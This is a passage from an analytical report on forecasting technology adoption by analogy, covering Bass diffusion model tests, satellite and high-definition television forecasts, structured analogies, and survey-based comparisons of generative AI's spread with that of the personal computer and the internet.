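| The single most similar older product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 | 53% |
| A formula relating $p$ and $q$ to product features | 54% |
| The best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| The target's own sales, fitted with hindsight | 14% |

The researchers judged similarity on 13 features, such as whether the product was portable and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it. The single most similar product did not give a significantly better forecast than one picked at random, and the three or five most similar were not clearly better than three or five random ones. Averaging across several products did help, though most of the gain came from the first five or six. For DVD players, the most similar product gave an error of 113% and the average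 of the five most similar gave 16%. For digital cameras, however, averaging raised the error from 60% to 67%.

The last two rows of the table show where the errors came from. A Bass curve can follow real sales fairly closely, with an error of 14%, so the formula caused only a small part of the error. Even the best match among the 23 older products gave an error of 30%, because no two products sold in quite the same pattern. Most of the remaining error came from not knowing in advance which older product would match best.

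The newer products also spread faster than the older ones. The formula based on product features underestimated $q$ by 0.26 on average, a large error when a typical $q$ is about 0.38. Short sales histories tend to exaggerate $q$, which explains part of the apparent rise, but a rise remained after the researchers allowed for this. They suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, or that prices may have fallen faster.

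Choosing a source from the same industry doesn't solve the problem either. Goodwin and colleagues examined published values of $p$ and $q$ for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant difference between the groups. A forecaster who picks an older electronics product because the new one is also electronic may therefore do little better than choosing at random.

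The test favored analogies in two ways. The researchers took the size of each market from the target's actual sales, which no forecaster could have known. They also excluded older products with fewer than five years of sales figures, which removed many failures. Even so, the errors were about as large as those in ordinary business forecasts. A 1967 study of 16 firms found an average error of 49% for new consumer products, and a later survey implies about 60% for products new to the world. The comparison is rough because the firms were forecasting different products over different periods, but it provides no evidence that analogies are much more accurate than the forecasts managers already make.

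### Satellite television

One forecast that used an analogy did much better than this average. In 1992, DIRECTV was preparing to sell satellite television and wanted to know how many Americans would subscribe in its market over five years. In *DIRECTV*, Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) combined a survey of what people intended to buy with what they call guessing by analogy. According to Goodwin and colleagues, managers had to say whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. They chose cable, which was probably the closer match because its customers also paid every month for more channels.

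Schaeffler (2000), in *U.S. DBS Subscriber Growth*, reports that American satellite television services gained 1.1 million subscribers in their first year, 1.9 million in the second, and 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 million in the next three. By January 2000 they had about 12 million subscribers, or 12% of homes with television. Bass and colleagues judged their own forecast "quite good" when they compared it with the actual figures for 1994 to 1999.

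The survey probably mattered as much as the analogy. Satellite television served a familiar purpose, so people could say fairly sensibly whether they wanted it, which gave the researchers a basis for estimating $m$. But this is only one forecast, and the forecasters evaluated it themselves against five yearly results. Even a method that is typically wrong by half will produce some close forecasts.

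Other reported successes have the same weakness. The University of Notre Dame's *The Bass Model In Action* mentions that RCA used a modified Bass model in the mid-1980s to forecast music CD sales accurately from CD player sales. It also describes a 1980 forecast for solar batteries, for which the US Department of Energy surveyed home builders. The department concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for satisfied users to recommend it and postponed its plans, so nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

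Link Resources forecast 1.8 million satellite homes by 1985, but there were none. *When Media Are New* explains that the service proved too costly to launch. No choice of $p$ and $q$ could have prevented this error, because the Bass model measures time from the day a product goes on sale. Some people certainly wanted satellite television, since 20 to 25% of households in western states such as Montana and Idaho, which had few local stations or cable systems, bought dishes for $2,000 to $3,000 in the 1980s. When a cheaper service arrived in 1994, it passed 1.8 million subscribers in its second year. Link's number was therefore plausible for a new service, but about ten years too early.

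### High-definition television

In the late 1980s, three market forecasts shaped Congress's debate over whether to support American makers of high-definition television (HDTV). Webre (1989) assessed the forecasts for the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office in *The Scope of the High-Definition Television Market and Its Implications for Competitiveness*.

The consultants Darby Associates showed how much a forecast depends on the analogy chosen. If HDTV grew as colour television and the video recorder had, Americans would buy 18.6 million sets a year by 2008, and a set would cost only a few hundred dollars more than an ordinary one. If it followed projection television, which was mostly found in businesses, they would buy fewer than 150,000, and the price would stay at about $2,500.

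Two trade groups gave single forecasts. The Electronic Industries Association expected sales of 13.1 million sets in 2003, and the American Electronics Association expected 11 million in 2010. Webre thought all the forecasts except the projection-television scenario were near the top of the likely range. He said the video recorder's success might be a poor guide because a recorder added something to a television set, while an HDTV set would have to replace one. Consumer video recorders had also failed for ten years before one sold well. None of the forecasts allowed for outright failure.

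Webre also cited an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compared HDTV with ordinary sets. When people watched football on 18-inch screens from ten feet away, 89% preferred the ordinary set, although a fault in the ordinary tape may have affected this result. When they watched the opening of the 1984 Olympics on 28-inch screens from three feet away, 95% preferred HDTV. The value of the new picture depended heavily on screen size and viewing distance.

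Bayus (1993), in *High-Definition Television*, reached a different conclusion about the same forecasts. He estimated $p$, $q$, $m$ and the pattern of price changes for older home appliances, then grouped those with similar histories. According to Albers, he asked managers how to weight the groups so that the combination resembled HDTV as closely as possible. He concluded that one of the three reports was consistent with the history of appliances. But HDTV had no sales yet, so he could check his method only against other forecasts.

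The 2003 forecast of 13.1 million high-definition sets was at least three times too high. TWICE reported that manufacturers shipped 4.12 million digital sets of all kinds to American dealers that year. Benton's *HDTV Sets Now in Over 80 Percent of US Households* reports that only 3% of the television sets in American homes were high-definition in 2004.

Sales then grew very quickly. According to TV Technology's *U.S. HDTV households top two-thirds, says Leichtman Research Group*, the share of homes with at least one HDTV set rose from 17% in 2006 to 69% five years later, and the share with more than one rose from 4% to about a third. If each home with more than one set had two, ownership rose from about 21 to 102 sets per 100 homes. Across around 118 million homes, that would mean Americans bought roughly 19 million sets a year, not counting replacements. The forecast of 11 million for 2010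 was therefore too low, and Darby's popular scenario for 2008 was close.

Webre was right to doubt that HDTV would succeed quickly, but wrong to think that forecasts of its eventual size were on the high side. He probably made this mistake partly because he expected flat panels, if they came at all, to be a premium product. Instead, they became the ordinary kind of set and made large screens practical in most living rooms, and the MIT experiment suggests that HDTV looks better on large screens.

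Knowing the size of the market would not have made the analogies accurate. HDTV was also one of the 21 targets in the electronics test. Its most similar older product gave an error of 78% and the average of five gave 62%, although the best of the 23 would have given 23%.

### Forecasts that use the first sales

Analogies work better once a product has been on sale for a while, because the forecaster can then scale an older product's curve to the new product's early figures. *An analogical approach to the long term forecasting of major new product* (1989) tested this with colour television in Western Europe. It proposed that new products spread in many different patterns, but that products in one group may share a characteristic shape. Using only the first four or six years of sales in a country, the study forecast sales three and five years ahead. It found the results encouraging, and close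 to the best that trend-based projections of this kind could achieve.

This was an easy kind of analogy because the source and the target were the same product in neighbouring countries. People used it for the same thing, and it had already succeeded elsewhere. The results are much weaker evidence about whether colour television would have been a good guide to the home computer.

Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, used a simpler method to forecast how many people would try new groceries and prescription drugs. They calculated the share of a product's first-year triers who had usually tried it by week 13. If that share were 40% and 200 people in a panel had tried a new product by week 13, they would forecast 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 triers by the end of the year. In 12 national launches, the year-end forecasts had an average error of 13%, compared with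 27 to 30% for three statistical models. In a second test on 34 other data sets, all for new drugs, the error was 43% lower than for the best model.

Wright and Stern averaged many older launches and did not look for the most similar one, and they forecast only nine months ahead. Their method also needs no estimate of $m$, since the first 13 weeks of data show roughly how popular the product is. These data don't exist before a product goes on sale.

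Some useful information is available before launch. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that the longer the time between a product's development and its launch, the lower $p$ was and the later sales peaked. Including this incubation time significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life. Forecasters may learn more about pace from incubation time than from the product's category, but it doesn't show whether the product will succeed.

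### Structured analogies

Analogies can also predict events that don't follow a curve. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a fixed procedure for this, because people usually choose one analogy and argue from it:

1. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as she can.
2. She rates how similar each one is to the case in question.
3. She matches the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
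4. An administrator, not the expert, works out the forecast from these answers.

The last step stops an expert from listing three cases that point one way and then forecasting the opposite because it feels right.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict the decisions the parties had made. Experts who used their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Letting experts work together did not help.

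The gain from 32% to 46% is the fairer measure of the procedure because it includes everyone who used it. The 60% comes from experts who were self-selected by what they knew, and they might have done better than the others without any procedure. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, expertise did not appear to affect accuracy, which is some evidence against this, though general expertise is different from having lived through a very similar case.

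Later accounts tend to quote the better figures. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, written by the method's proponents, gives 60% as the result for structured analogies without mentioning that it applies to a subgroup. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that the method cut errors by 39% when experts had at least two analogies. For everyone who used it, the error fell from 68% to 54%, a cut of about a fifth. The Wharton article also gives 62% for simulated interaction, in which people role-play the parties in a conflict, so analogies were not clearly the best method even for these questions.

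All of these results come from the researchers who developed the method and concern conflicts. An independent test on the adoption of new products would be more relevant. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, reviewed the research on forecasting before launch and found no studies of whether showing managers sales curves from similar products would improve their judgement. They expect managers to do badly without help, since people struggle to extend even a straight line accurately.

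### What carries over to general-purpose technologies

The market size $m$ is the hardest number to borrow for a general-purpose technology. Sales in every year of the Bass model are proportional to $m$, so a forecaster who counts only a tenth of the eventual users will forecast only a tenth of actual sales each year, even if her $p$ and $q$ are right. Albers recalls that the German operator T-Mobile at first thought only business travellers needed mobile phones, because they were short of time. Millions of teenagers with plenty of time later bought them for entertainment.

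A survey can't easily fill this gap. DIRECTV could ask people whether they wanted more channels, but Albers argues that people can't say whether they would buy something really new when they don't clearly know what it could do for them. Prospective home-computer buyers in 1983, who mostly named household budgeting as the intended use, had the same difficulty.

The problem is worse for a network or platform, because the forecaster has to add up the demand for every possible use. *When Media Are New* gives the example of running optical fibre to every American home, at perhaps $1,000 per household, or more than $100 billion in total. Forecasters could easily leave out a service that nobody had thought of yet, as they did with the new services that followed touch-tone dialling. They could also overestimate demand, because a service may succeed without the new network. By the late 1980s, better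 compression allowed some of the services that fibre's promoters advertised to run over ordinary digital telephone lines.

The Bass curve also has only one peak. The 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues cites research showing that many products go through a "saddle", in which adoption falls sharply after rapid growth and takes several years to recover. Albers drew curves from the timing and steepness of each product's own sales peak and compared them with its actual sales. For home computers, the curve explained 99.7% of the variation up to the peak, but over the whole period it fitted worse than a flat line at average sales. The curve for colour television did almost as badly, so the problem is not limited to technologies with many uses, but it matters more for them because each new use can start another period of growth.

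Averaging five or six sources was the most reliable improvement in the electronics test, but it is difficult with general-purpose technologies. Baily and colleagues list only sixteen, few of which have yearly adoption figures. A forecaster who wants six good sales histories will have to include consumer products, whose uses were mostly fixed from the start.

Structured analogies need no sales histories, and they can be used for questions about capability and social impact that the Bass model leaves out. Experts could list earlier technologies and record for each whether its main use was the one its makers expected, whether it replaced the older technology, and how many years passed before productivity rose. Nobody seems to have tested the procedure on such questions. The experts who did best in Green and Armstrong's study had direct experience of their analogies, and such experts would be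 hard to find for older technologies. Many people lived through the arrival of the personal computer and the internet, but no one alive has put electric motors into a steam-powered factory.

The most promising analogy is between two places that adopt the same technology at different times. Albers reports that before companies such as T-Mobile entered Eastern European markets, they forecast demand there using figures from countries that already had mobile phones. The companies knew what people used the phones for and roughly what they would pay, so they had to adjust only for differences such as income and competition. Forecasters in the first country to adopt a technology cannot use this method because they have no earlier figures.

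## Artificial intelligence compared with the personal computer and the internet

Forecasters who compare two technologies usually have to rely on figures that different people collected for different purposes. Generative AI and the computer can be compared more directly, because in 2024 three economists asked Americans about their use of AI in almost the same words the US government had used to ask about computers in 1984.

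### One question, forty years apart

The 1984 question came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Interviewers asked employed people whether they directly used a computer for their job, and asked everyone about computer use at home. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked just over 10,000 adults aged 18 to 64 matching questions about generative AI in August and November 2024. They first gave a definition and examples such as ChatGPT, because some people know the products better than the general term. A quarter of respondents had never heard of generative AI and skipped the rest of the questions about it.

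The respondents came from a non-random online panel. The economists set quotas for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weighted the answers to match official figures, but people who fill in online surveys may still be unusually comfortable with technology. The Pew Research Center's survey is a useful check because it drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. It found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, close to the 29% in the economists' survey, although Pew asked some months earlier and counted anyone who had ever tried it.

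To line up the technologies, Bick and colleagues counted years from each one's first mass-market product. Most of the milestones below come from their paper and from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary they wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The latest AI figure, for May 2026, comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

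| Technology | Starting point | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981, the IBM PC | 20% after 3 years, about 40% after 12, 66% after 20 |
| Internet | April 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic | 20% after 2 years, about 40% after 5, 60% after 7 |
| Generative AI | November 2022, ChatGPT | 39% after 2 years, 62% after 3½ |

The 20% figure for computers in 1984 is higher than that year's 8.2% household ownership rate because most early users had a computer at work. About 25% of workers used one for their job, while only 5% of adults used one at home.

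The economists have since revised their AI figures upwards. They first estimated that 39.4% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which uses the same survey, now gives 44.6% for that quarter. The revision is about as large as the growth in use over the following eight months. It is too small to change the comparison with the internet, where the gap was about twenty points, but it matters for the comparison of computers and AI at work, where the gap was very small.

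In the working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 27% of workers used AI two years after ChatGPT's release, while 25% had used a computer three years after the IBM PC's. Bick and colleagues concluded that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the computer, and they kept that wording in October 2025, when they had already raised their overall figure to 45%. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 gives the same usage figures but concludes that adoption at work was faster. Either description was defensible for 2024.

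Later figures suggest that workers have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The economist Alan Krueger found from the government's survey that about 37% of workers used a computer at work in 1989, eight years after the IBM PC was released. But the Stanford lab tracks three surveys of AI use at work, and one of them recently showed a fall while the other two rose towards 50%.

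### Does the result depend on the starting dates?

Bick and colleagues chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology's first mass-market product appeared. They note that three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977. If 1977 is the starting date, the personal computer took seven years to reach 20% instead of three, and AI's adoption looks even faster by comparison.

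AI's lead over the internet is much smaller if its starting date is moved back to 2020, when OpenAI first offered outside developers access to GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. Counting from then, AI took about six years to reach 62%, while the internet was at roughly 50% after six years. At work, the working paper's 27% would then have come after four years, when computers had probably reached about the same share. By 2026, AI was ahead of the computer at work under either starting date.

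Some comparisons use a different rule to date the start of each technology. CCIA's *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), by a trade association for technology companies, plots generative AI against the smartphone, the internet, the car and electricity. It dates electricity from Edison's first power station in 1882, and finds that ten per cent of American homes had a connection about three decades later. Starting from 1894, the date Jovanovic and Rousseau give for electricity, would shorten that period to about 18 years. Dating AI from its first working system, as CCIA does for electricity, would put its start in the 1950s.

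### A free service on machines people already own

The IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981 without a screen or a disk drive. ChatGPT was free, and about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had internet access at home in 2022, so almost anyone could try it the day it launched. In the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming describes computers and the internet as "base layers" that let people adopt AI easily.

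The survey offers a rough test of how much this mattered, because employers paid for most of the computers that people used in 1984.

| Share using the technology | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For work (workers) | 25% | 27% |
| Outside work (all adults) | 5% | 34% |

When someone else paid for the computer, it had spread about as widely after three years as AI did after two. When families had to pay, AI spread almost seven times as widely as the computer. Cost therefore probably explains much of AI's lead. Part of the gap may also come from the questions asked, since the 1984 question covered only use at home, while the AI question covered any use outside the job, including on a phone.

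Fast adoption of a free service is a weaker sign of importance than fast sales of an expensive machine. Bick and colleagues likewise argue that similar adoption rates at work need not mean that the two technologies are equally useful.

The comparison better predicted who would use AI. Workers with a university degree were about twice as likely as others to use AI in 2024, as they were to use computers in 1984. In both cases, use rose with earnings up to about the 80th percentile, then declined. Industries that took up computers early also tended to take up AI early, with a correlation of 0.71. However, more men than women used AI, whereas more women than men used computers at work because so many secretaries were women. AI use was also spread more evenly across occupations. In every broad occupational group, between 15% and 50% of workers used AI, while computer use in 1984 was above 50%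 in three groups and below 10% in two.

Early differences between occupations in computer use lasted for decades. If AI follows the same pattern, the jobs that use it most now are a reasonable guide to which will use it most in 2040.

### Occasional use and daily use

The 62% for May 2026 includes everyone who says they use generative AI. According to the Stanford lab, nearly 90% of them use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. About 55% of adults therefore use it weekly and about 15% daily. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports similar results from a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI at work and 13% used it daily.

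The 1984 survey didn't ask how often people used their computers, so nobody can make the same comparison for daily use. Bick and colleagues estimated the share of work hours that involves AI. For example, someone who works 40 hours a week and reports using AI on several days, for 15 minutes to an hour each day, uses it for between 1.3% of the week (two days of 15 minutes) and 10% (four days of an hour). Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, the estimate was 1.3% to 5.4% of work hours in November 2024. The published paper gives a range of 1% to 7%.

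If the quarter of workers who used a computer in 1984 did so for one hour of an eight-hour day, computer use took up about 3% of all work hours, well within AI's range. At three hours a day, the share was more than 9%, above the top of that range. Many of those users were secretaries and clerks who may have spent much of the day at a keyboard. The computer could easily have taken up a larger share of work hours than AI, even though AI had the larger share of users.

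Newer data show that workers' use of AI is spread thinly across tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers, showing them the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asking which ones they did, and which they did with AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of individual tasks are done with AI by a majority of the workers who do them, and for no task does that share exceed 70%.

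Even in the occupations with the highest use, such as computer research, where 87% of workers use AI, people use it for different parts of the job. Age, education and sex explain little of the variation in use between people who do similar tasks. Experience explains more, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This suggests that each worker has to spend time learning to use AI, and it gives some reason to expect workers to use it for more of their tasks as they gain experience.

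The tasks people use AI for also look more like those of a general-purpose technology than of a household product. When workers in 2024 ranked the tasks AI helped with most, writing came first, but at least 10% of users put each of eight tasks in their top two. People had asked what job the home computer would do, and a forecaster who asked the same about the chatbot in 2022 would have had trouble naming one.

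### Firms and measured productivity

Firms have moved more slowly than individuals, though how much more slowly depends on how one counts them.

| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Firms with 250 or more employees doing so | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |
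| Workers employed by a firm that uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers using generative AI every workday | November 2025 | 12% |

The first two rows come from the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, as reported by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The third row is the FRED series, and the last two come from Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve.

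Allen traces most of the differences between estimates of AI adoption to firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of the workforce, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. If every firm of that larger size used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9% measured by firms and 56% measured by workers. The wording of the survey question also affects the estimate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked about any business function, the figure rose to about 18%.

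In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, the share among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The two series aren't directly comparable, so the dip may have been real. If so, it was brief, like the slowdown in mobile phone subscriptions before 1993, which could have been mistaken for saturation. The next comparison will also be difficult, because on 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau started asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, following an executive order.

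Private data can give a much higher figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data appear to cover customers of Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, and those customers are probably keener on new software than the average business.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI did so for about an hour and a half a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected employment to rise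 by 0.5%.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. The answers had been almost identical two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These figures count firms rather than workers, so a few very large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentages much.

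National productivity is harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the average since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a faster annualised rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, but manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3%, and quarterly figures vary a lot.

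An effect of the size workers report would be hard to see in these numbers. In November 2024, Bick and colleagues asked AI users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The answers came to 5.4% of users' hours, or 1.4% of all workers' hours. Because users earn more than average, the saving was worth 1.9% of labour input. They multiplied this by labour's share of output, which they took to be 0.57, and got a potential gain of 1.1%. Spread over two years, that would add about half a percentage point a year.

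It may also overstate the gain. The economists point out that workers whose employers don't know about the saved time may take it as a break. Poleg adds in *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* that people can miss small savings, or credit AI with time they would have saved anyway.

### Forecasts that borrowed an older path

Nobody seems to have published a forecast in November 2022 that simply copied the adoption curve of the personal computer or the internet, but such forecasts are easy to reconstruct. After three and a half years, the computer's curve gives AI use by about 21% of adults, and the internet's gives about 30%. The actual figure was 62%. For use at work, the computer's curve gives about 26%, compared with an actual 45%. All three forecasts would have been much too low, as one would expect when the earlier technologies were more expensive and had less existing technology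 to build on.

Published forecasts have mostly drawn general lessons from earlier technologies rather than using their adoption curves. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) observed that broadband, cloud computing, mobile devices and social media took longer to deploy than technologists predicted but had wider effects. They left open whether AI would be an exception. Their lesson is Amara's law applied to four digital technologies, and it can't be scored because it gives no date or measure. The claim that deployment is slower than predicted has looked doubtful for individuals, who adopted AI faster than they did the internet, but it fits firms much better.

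Their employment forecast was more specific. American programmers became enormously more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet there were 11 times as many of them in 2020, because people wanted much more software as it got cheaper. Farm jobs fell by three-quarters between 1940 and 2020 because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cuéllar and colleagues infer that AI could create jobs in fields where, as in programming, demand grows a lot as prices fall. This reasoning is sound only if people keep doing the work that AI makes cheaper, which the history of programming before 2020 can't test.

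Three economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimated in *Miracle or Myth?* that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year over ten years to growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. They based their estimate of how quickly AI would spread partly on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which are closer comparisons for AI than a consumer product would be. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect similar gains in the near future, about half a point a year, though on a different measure. The OECD forecast runs to about 2034, and an effect of that size is too small to detect in two years of national data.

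*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will follow the course of older technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change before they can gain much from it. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. They think the last stage is the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also dispute the adoption surveys, and think it quite possible that generative AI has spread more slowly than the PC did if one counts hours of use instead of users and allows for the price of a PC.

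Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI advances explosively within a few years, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He pointed out that doctors, lawyers and officials had taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. The surveys support him on this, since 45% of workers use AI for their jobs but only a quarter of firms say they use it. His side of the debate also argues that AI could speed up AI research inside a handful of companies, which would need very little diffusion.

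Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be closer to right so far about economic effects, because most firms report none. This is weak evidence, though, because many people who think large effects will begin only when AI can do whole jobs would also expect roughly the same in 2026. Later in 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that AI able to do nearly everything people do, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology. Their main disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become and when, which adoption curves cannot settle.

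Firms' own short-range plans have been a better guide than any of the analogies. Allen notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that about this share were using it by the end of June. The following winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the Census Bureau's survey, firms expected use to reach 22% within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use of between 17% and 20% up to early May. Use had passed 24% by October, so the plans were at most a few months early. In the Stanford lab's summary, firms in most of the seven countries surveyed in mid-2026 expected their use of generative AI to fall over the next three years, a forecast that can't yet be checked.

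| Forecast | Source | Pace | Social impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed: AI use by adults follows the computer's curve | Personal computer | Too low | – |
| Constructed: AI use by adults follows the internet's curve | Internet | Too low | – |
| Constructed: little visible effect on productivity by the fourth year | Personal computer | – | About right so far |
| Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024: slower than expected, wider effects | Broadband, cloud, mobile devices, social media | No date given | No date given |
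| Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024: 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | Earlier general-purpose technologies | – | Due about 2034 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: transformation over decades | Electricity and other general-purpose technologies | Too early to say | About right so far |
| Firms, winter 2025–26: 22% using AI within six months | None, their own plans | About right | – |

### What the comparison implied about capability

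An adoption curve shows only how many people use a technology. If chatbots could do nothing more than draft e-mails, 62% of adults might still use them, and the comparison with the internet would look the same. Bick and colleagues made no claim about what AI would be able to do, so this report does not assess them on that question.

People who call AI the new personal computer usually expect more than wide use. They expect it to get steadily better and cheaper, which it has. They may also expect a tool that carries out procedures its makers already understand, as the personal computer did. In 1985, four years after the IBM PC was released, personal computers mostly ran spreadsheets, word processors and games, which followed methods that people had already worked out.

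In the fourth year of chatbots, their successors were finding new methods. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI in the same month. The strongest models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

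Anyone who expected AI to have the personal computer's abilities would therefore have been wrong about the kind of thing AI could do. Even studying AI closely could mislead. Cuéllar and colleagues observed in 2024 that one system could write bedtime stories and another could beat anyone at Go, but that each was "practically useless" outside its own area. Two years later, the same general models were writing software and proving theorems. The group had rightly advised readers to assume that progress would continue or speed up.

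Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about capability are harder to score. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that people are already close to the limit of what is possible at such tasks. Mathematics turned out to have plenty of room above the best human performance, but that doesn't show whether forecasting and persuasion do.

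The proofs do fit their distinction between what AI can do and how quickly people adopt it. A mathematician can accept a proof as soon as a computer has checked it, without reorganising a department or asking a lawyer. Medical secretaries are at the other extreme. One widely used measure of what AI could help with implies that 61% of them should be using it, but only 16.8% do, probably because patients' records are confidential and mistakes have serious consequences. Better models alone would not remove either obstacle, and the history of the personal computer, which was first used for spreadsheets and word processing, gives little idea of how long hospitals will take to deal with them.
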